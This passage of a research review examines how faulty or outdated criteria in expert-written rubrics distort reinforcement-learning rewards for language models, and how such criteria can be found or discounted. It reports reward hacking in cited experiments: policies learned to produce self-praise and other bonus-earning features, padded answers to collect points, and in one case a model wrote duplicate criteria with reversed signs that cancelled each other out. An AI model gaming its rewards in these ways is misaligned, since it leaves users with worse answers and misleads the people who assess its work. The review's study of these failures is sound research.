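Suppose a new guideline has lowered the blood pressure at which doctors start treatment from 140 to 130, but a rubric still gives 5 points for mentioning 140 as the threshold. It also sensibly deducts 8 points for a false medical statement. The other criteria are sound and worth 20 points in total, so the maximum is 25. The policy writes four answers that all meet these other criteria, and the last two columns show their standardized GRPO scores.

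| Answer | Points if the grader notices the false claim | Score if it notices | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment starts at 130 | 20 | −0.17 | −1 |
| Treatment starts at 140 | 17 | −1.22 | +1 |
| It used to start at 140 and now starts at 130 | 25 | +1.57 | +1 |
| It starts somewhere between the two, so ask your doctor | 20 | −0.17 | −1 |

The correct and direct answer never gets the highest score. If the grader notices the false claim, the highest-scoring answer mentions the old threshold beside the new one, which is accurate and only adds some unnecessary text. If the grader misses the false claim, the false answer scores just as well.

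The penalty works only if the grader detects the error often enough. Asserting the old threshold gains 5 points and loses 8 if the error is detected, so it raises the average score whenever the probability of detection is below 62.5%. In the HealthBench cases described earlier, GPT-4.1 detected an error in 45% of the answers that both physicians considered inaccurate. At that rate, the false answer gains 1.4 points on average. The penalty would have to exceed 11 points to remove that gain, but PRBench allowed its experts to assign at most 10.

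Scores also depend on how the grader applies the rubric. A strict grader might withhold the 5 points from an answer that calls 140 the old threshold, while a lenient one might give them to the vague answer. HealthBench's grader reads one criterion at a time, but the training graders in both studies read the whole rubric at once. A grader that reads the whole rubric might treat the faulty criterion as a medical fact and apply the 8-point penalty to the correct answer. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

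If the penalty were exactly 5 points and the grader never missed it, the true and the false answer would tie. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports a case of criteria canceling this way. During training, a language model wrote new criteria for judging whether a video clip was humorous. It copied two existing criteria word for word and reversed their signs, so each original and its copy added up to zero for every answer. This weakened the signal that GRPO learns from.

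Asserting the false claim is the best supported of the four responses, although the evidence comes from related experiments. The policies that Zhu and Kang trained on wrong mathematics answers learned to give those answers more often. In the closest experiment with rubrics, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). In six of eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature for its own sake after 68 to 478 steps.

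Wang and colleagues also found that the policy discovered a feature sooner if, early in training, its good answers already tended to contain it. If the same holds for experts' mistakes, the most dangerous mistaken criteria are those that competent answers often meet anyway. Most features spread quickly once discovered, but a rigid output format spread more slowly. The untrained model could produce that format in only 66% of attempts when asked.

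The idea that models would learn to mention the wrong claim beside the right one is an inference from the two studies, in which models learned to pad their answers with items that earned points. No one has checked whether any of those items came from a false criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policy gained more on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, than on any other kind of criterion they distinguished, going from 25.6% to 60.4%. The policy was responding to criteria that asked for disclaimers. It is unknown whether a policy would also hedge with vague wording to satisfy a false criterion.

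The fourth possibility is that the policy learns what the rubric's author tends to believe or want. Mahmoud and colleagues measured part of this. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and calculated the probability that the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rose steadily during training with the strong grader. The policy increasingly wrote as if it had been given the rubric, including on prompts held out from training.

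The original model earned 75% of the medical points when it could read the rubric, but only 25% when it couldn't. So much of what it could learn from training was which parts of its existing knowledge the rubric's author would ask for. If many criteria reflect an expert's outdated view, the model could presumably learn that view too, but nobody has shown this for false beliefs.

How a rubric's author interprets the task can matter as much as whether the facts are right. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which explains how to write rubrics for training, uses the request "improve my Spanish" as an example. A rubric based on a literal reading of this request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, even if the context calls for something else. The paper warns that a policy trained on such rubrics will learn to favor the surface wording of a request, but it presents this as a design principle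 and reports no measurement of it.

### Training on clean and on corrupted rubrics

Aich and colleagues deliberately corrupted expert rubrics but did not train any policies. As the next experiment, they propose comparing policies trained on clean rubrics with policies trained on corrupted ones. Nobody seems to have published that comparison since.

The study's damaged rubrics would need changes before they could be used to train a model. They cover sixty tasks, a small number for that purpose, and each damaged version has a quarter, half or three quarters of its criteria altered, far more than the 2% to 10% estimated for medical rubrics. None of the defects replaces a correct fact with a false or outdated one, such as a wrong dose or an old threshold.

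Wang and colleagues' bonus experiment comes close in design, because each policy differs from a clean one in a single, known way. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with a bonus of 0.5, equal to the clean score they counted as success. The table shows results on HealthBench and two tests of general ability for the clean policy and the three policies that learned to exploit the bonus.

| Policy | HealthBench | Arena-Hard (general requests) | WritingBench (writing) |
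|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean reward | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The policy learned less with each of the three bonuses than it would have without them, and the bonus for self-praise left it worse than before training. This bonus applied to every prompt, whereas an expert's mistake would usually be smaller and apply to only one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a pattern that many rubrics share than about a single false criterion.

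Two side experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come closer to correcting faulty criteria, though in generated rubrics. In one, the researchers changed only the points. They gave negative points to the 2.6% of medical criteria that rewarded needless tests, gave no points to formatting and duplicate criteria, and tripled the points of the most critical ones. The policy trained on these rubrics scored 25.3% on appropriateness, compared with 26.0% for the policy trained on the unchanged rubrics, and coverage was practically the same.

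In the other, a language model rewrote the criteria into a few broader ones. It was told that some of the originals might be "simply wrong" and that it should settle contradictions. Without the added conditions for failing a criterion, the rewritten rubrics led to an appropriateness of 34.5%, compared with 34.9% for the original wording grouped in the same way. If the rewriting removed any errors, that did not measurably improve the policy.

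The earlier arithmetic predicts these null results for a policy at this level. In the simplified rubric, with 2.6% faulty criteria and a policy that meets 60% of the sound ones, the faulty criteria make up about 2% of the reward variance. The same corrections might matter more for a policy that meets 98% of the sound criteria. Neither test could detect individual false beliefs, because no one checked the rewritten criteria for factual accuracy, and appropriateness is a different measure.

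### Whether learned errors spread

Habits that rubrics reward can spread to other prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on one set of medical prompts, where its answers became 2.8 times as long. On HealthBench, which it had not trained on, its answers became 1.7 times as long. As on the first set, raters without a rubric found the HealthBench answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and slightly worse overall, though the decline in overall quality was only a quarter as large.

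The effect was smaller still on unrelated tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the bonuses for words and blessing phrases lowered the HealthBench score by 3 to 4 points relative to the clean policy but left the scores on general requests and writing almost unchanged. Only the policy that had learned to praise itself did worse on all three tests. These scores may understate how far the habits spread, because they measure the quality of the answers, not how often a habit appears. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models judging general requests sometimes give higher scores to answers that show the habit.

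The closest evidence on whether models learn false facts from faulty rubrics is indirect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested its medical policies on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions scored without a rubric. After rubric training, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, while the larger model's barely changed, from 69.0% to 68.9%. A policy that had learned many false medical facts should have lost more. But the test's 1,273 questions would seldom cover the specific dose or threshold that a faulty criterion had taught, and these policies were probably still learning mostly from sound criteria.

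## Tests of ways to find or discount faulty criteria

Physicians overlook faults when they reread criteria quickly, and language models that look for defects directly raise too many false alarms. A strong policy can help by showing experts which criteria it keeps failing, but those criteria may be sound and hard to meet rather than wrong.

### Reviewing what a strong policy misses

Experts can look for faulty criteria by reviewing only the ones a policy misses, which takes fewer reviews per fault as the policy improves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 criteria are faulty, and a policy that answers each prompt once meets 98% of the sound criteria and 30% of the faulty ones. It misses about 19 sound criteria and 21 faulty ones, so experts find 21 faults in about 40 reviews. If it met only 60% of the sound criteria and still 30% of the faulty ones, it would miss 388 sound criteria, and finding the same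 21 faults would take about 409 reviews.

Grader mistakes make the list longer. With 5% of verdicts reversed at random, it has about 86 criteria but no more faulty ones than before. Regrading the misses before sending them to experts would remove most of the extra criteria.

Having the policy answer each prompt several times can shorten the list further. If it writes eight answers, the experts can review only the criteria that at least five answers miss. They would then find about 24 of the 30 faulty criteria and see almost no sound ones, provided that the policy misses sound criteria by accident. But the 2% of sound criteria it misses could instead be 19 difficult ones that it never meets. All 19 would then stay on the list, and more answers would not help the experts tell them from the faulty ones.

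The experts never see the nine faulty criteria that the single answer met. The policy may have met some of these by chance, and further answers would expose them. It meets others every time because it makes the same mistake as the rubric's author, for instance when both give a blood-pressure threshold from the same old textbooks, and more answers cannot expose these. Randomly checking the criteria the policy met would be inefficient, since fewer than one in 100 is faulty. Comparing criteria with a current guideline can catch a shared outdated belief because the result doesn't depend on what the policy writes. Reviewing only failed criteria also overlooks missing ones, since the policy can't fail a criterion that isn't in the rubric.

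### Telling a hard question from a wrong label

Comparing many models of different ability can help separate hard questions from wrong ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, the probability that a model's answer matches the benchmark's label is

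P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The floor c is the probability for a very weak model, often close to guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

The next table applies the formula to three invented questions with four options each, using c = 0.25 and a = 2.

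| Question | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, right label (b = 0, d = 1) | 34% | 91% |
| Hard, right label (b = 2, d = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Moderate, wrong label (b = 0, d = 0) | 22% | 3% |

The strong model usually fails both the hard question and the mislabeled one, but greater ability raises the chance of matching the label on the hard question and lowers it on the mislabeled one. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and rank the questions by how much better the d = 0 fit explains the models' answers.

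They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, in which the models chose the best of several answers or solved multiple-choice questions. One mislabeled item asks about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled as better claims that "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings", while the rejected answer gives sensible advice on hierarchy and formal titles.

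Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabeled, not counting items with more than one defensible answer. Of all 874 items that the method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. There are about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method would miss roughly 550 suspect items and catch about 710. A simpler method, which ranked items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label, was right for 91.5% of its top 200.

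GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading the arguments of up to three strong models on each side. Land and Bikel inspected the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a label when they would have called the item ambiguous. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but all the strong models could still share a mistake.

Experts and models disagreed most directly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote and checked. The method flagged six of its 165 questions. Land and Bikel could not judge the science themselves, so they treated the specialists' labels as correct and counted all six as false alarms. On these questions, weak models seem to have answered almost at random, while strong ones tended to choose the same plausible option, which the specialists had marked wrong. This pattern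 would appear whether the option was a clever trap or the label was wrong.

A model's training can hide faults. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), agreed with 78% of the flagged preference labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them, but they can't tell which. A policy already trained on a rubric would likewise be poorly suited to finding that rubric's faults, because it may have learned to satisfy the faulty criteria.

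To apply the method to rubrics, researchers would have to grade many models' answers against the same criteria. When Land and Bikel used fewer models, precision among the 100 highest-ranked items fell from 98% to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with seven. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models, which is between the 15 and 29 in these tests.

The method could work well for outdated criteria if stronger models follow current guidelines more often. It could wrongly treat a criterion that rewards an unnecessary blood test as sound, since stronger models may mention more tests. If every model fails a criterion, there is no trend to fit. Land and Bikel had to remove 27 such items from their analysis and inspect them separately.

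### Giving doubtful criteria less influence

Developers who can't identify the faulty criteria may still be able to reduce their effect. Statistical corrections for noisy verifiers don't help much with this, because they need a known error rate and can't tell which criteria are wrong. Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory to calculate the reward instead. They assume that each answer has a single quality z and that it meets a criterion with probability

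P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is another S-shaped function. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts a and b, and the researchers update it with new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, with extreme values treated as unlikely. If a criterion's verdicts have little to do with the others, its a should be low, and the criterion then counts for less, whatever points the expert gave it.

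However, the method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. It requires a to be positive, so it can give a faulty criterion a small weight but not a negative one, and meeting that criterion still raises the reward if everything else stays the same. This matters most for a strong policy. If a faulty criterion is the only difference between one answer and seven others, that answer still gets the standardized score of +2.65 calculated earlier, however small its lead. Reducing the weight of a faulty criterion therefore helps only while sound criteria still separate the answers.

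To test the effect of grader noise, Yazdani and colleagues corrupted verdicts on a fixed 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting GRPO scores with those from the original verdicts. At a corruption level of 0.20, their method was 3 to 7 points closer to the original scores than counting the criteria met, on a scale where 100% means perfect similarity. The method did slightly worse than counting when the noise affected all criteria equally or when the grader was more lenient with longer answers. For this test, they fitted a and b to each rubric, while in their main training runs the network predicted them. They treated GPT-5.5's verdicts as the truth, so a wrong criterion that it applied correctly would count as clean.

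Compared with ordinary GRPO, training with the new reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, but changed it by only −0.2 and +0.1 points for two other models. Much of the gain for Qwen3.5-4B came from criteria that the untrained model often missed. Some of these may have been faulty, and learning to meet faulty criteria would also raise this score.

The method can also save money by grading only the criteria that give the most information about quality. By its formula, a criterion that the policy meets 30% of the time gives 4.8 times as much information as one it meets 98% of the time, if both have the same a. For a strong policy, this selection would favor faulty criteria over sound ones unless the network had already given the faulty ones an a below about 46% of the sound criteria's.

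In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a new random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step and grade all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria. They aim to keep the policy from relying on one criterion that it can satisfy with a simple trick every time.

Suppose answer A meets one faulty criterion and answer B instead meets two sound ones, with all three worth the same points. B wins on the full rubric. If dropout removes each criterion half of the time, B wins half of the time, A wins one time in eight, and they tie otherwise. On average, training still favors B, but less strongly. When the answers differ only on the faulty criterion, dropout halves the number of updates toward the error, but no sound criterion offsets the updates that remain. Yang and colleagues likewise show that before standardization, dropout changes only the size of the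 average advantage.

Its benefit must come from the variation it adds. The researchers suggest, as an intuition, that this variation mainly disrupts answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The table shows the scores a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave their policies late in training, on rubrics the policies had not trained on.

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
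|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed a decline in scores during training. For the largest policy in medicine, the best score at any point in training was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half of the criteria removed. A developer who could afford the stronger grader might have done nearly as well without dropout by stopping training early. The decline came largely from the weak training grader, which credited responses with meeting criteria that Claude judged unmet. The experiment therefore tested grader error, with Claude deciding which verdicts were correct.

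A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If an expert writes the same mistaken belief into three criteria, dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes all three one time in eight, whereas Block Dropout removes them half of the time. It raised the stronger grader's scores further, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on criteria known to be wrong.

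### Rewriting the criteria

*MetaRubric* changes the rubric during training to deal with graders that give answers credit for content they lack. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and removed the information it required. GPT-4o-mini, a common training grader, still gave credit 82% of the time. One cause is loose wording. For example, a remark that guidelines vary between regions can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location". Rewriting the criterion as "asks for the patient's location" makes the requirement clear.

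After each stage of training, a model proposes a clearer version of a criterion. The researchers accept it only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate check finds the requirement unchanged. That check protects sound criteria, but it also preserves wrong ones. If a criterion gives points for an outdated blood-pressure threshold, the new version may make the old number clearer, and the grader would then reward it more reliably.

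The weight changes also don't discount faulty criteria. Criteria are grouped by importance and by how they relate to the facts of the case, and groups that the policy fails more often gain weight. A group with a 50% failure rate, when the average is 30%, gains about 2% per stage, up to a limit of 20%. A faulty criterion that a strong policy usually fails therefore slightly raises its group's weight.

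Another part of the method could discount false criteria. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content, then gives credit equal to the lowest score. An answer with the old threshold meets the first two conditions, but a grader that knows the current guideline could score its support at zero, so the answer would have no advantage over one with the current threshold. The researchers did not test this case, and the result would depend on the grader knowing the guideline better than the expert who wrote the criterion.

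*MetaRubric* began its HealthBench runs with criteria and points written by physicians. On the accuracy criteria of a difficult subset, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% untrained, 10.6% after ordinary GRPO and 13.0% with *MetaRubric*. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, reached 13.3% with the original rubrics. A new policy trained on the final revised rubrics scored only 9.0%, so the revised rubrics alone were not a better training signal than the originals. Each result comes from a single run.

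GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers during training, proposed the revisions, reviewed them and acted as the reference panel, and GPT-5.5 graded the HealthBench test. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with answers from experts, provided an independent check. Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% accuracy on it with *MetaRubric*, compared with 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. But the rubrics in that experiment contained the experts' answers from the start, so the gain doesn't show whether the method can correct wrong rubrics.

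Missing criteria are easier to address before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. One example correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a fourth checks that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

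A language model, not experts, wrote the starting rubrics. The researchers measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score. This accuracy averaged 70.1% across nine test sets before the repairs and 77.1% after, 3.1 points above the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Those accuracy figures depend on benchmark labels that may be wrong. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench and 10% of the difficult chat items in RewardBench, which supply two of the nine test sets. On a mislabeled pair such as the one about Japanese etiquette, a rubric gets a lower accuracy score for penalizing the false claim.

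The attack looks for bad answers that score well, so it finds missing and vague criteria. To find wrong criteria, a developer would need to look for good answers that score badly. An expert could write or approve an excellent answer to each prompt, and other experts could review every criterion that answer fails to meet. Unlike a review of a policy's failures, this would not depend on what the policy had learned, although the expert might share the rubric writer's mistakes.

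### Who decides when model and expert disagree

All of these methods may replace one error with another by letting strong models overrule experts. If a developer skipped the expert review in the first example and deleted every criterion the strong policy misses, they would remove 19 sound criteria along with the 21 faulty ones. The sound ones may be difficult requirements the policy has yet to learn, and deleting them would raise its score without improving its answers.

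A model's errors may also do more harm in training than the experts' errors they replace. If one model edits all the rubrics, it can introduce the same mistake into hundreds of them, while different experts' mistakes are largely unrelated and less likely to add up. Checking the edits with the same model or a closely related one may not reveal the mistake. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the model that confirms defects can pass into the rubric. When they repaired rubrics from descriptions of defects, without writing an answer that demonstrated them, accuracy on difficult chat items fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. They suggest that such repairs can penalize valid answers.

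How much to trust a model's objection depends on the subject. The model was rarely at fault in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, but the language models that audited medical criteria objected to hundreds that a guideline supported.

The reply to the objection is that models can propose corrections while experts decide. Land and Bikel call their output "a review queue and not a relabeling". In the word-sense study by Philippov and colleagues, most of GPT-5.5's objections led to a correction, but the lexicographers kept 96 of the 363 labels it disputed. Automatically removing every disputed label would have discarded those 96 as well.

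The experts' decision is weaker evidence if the model's opinion influences it. The physics reviewers had seen an AI-written assessment, while the lexicographers worked blind. For rubrics, reviewers could compare a criterion with a proposed correction without knowing which came from the model. After recording their first verdict, they could read the model's argument, in case it cites a recent guideline they had overlooked.

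One reviewer per criterion is probably not enough, because two physicians who reread the Japanese criteria almost never flagged the same one. Having three specialists independently review the 40 criteria in the first example would take 120 judgments, compared with 3,000 for the whole set. They could then correct any criterion that all three consider wrong and keep any that all three support.

If the specialists remain divided, neither the original criterion nor the model's correction is clearly right. Land and Bikel suggest that items without a single best answer may still be useful for training on preferences, where noise averages out over many examples. But a rubric criterion rewards the same side of the dispute each time its prompt comes up, so it is safer to give such a criterion no points in training and record the disagreement.
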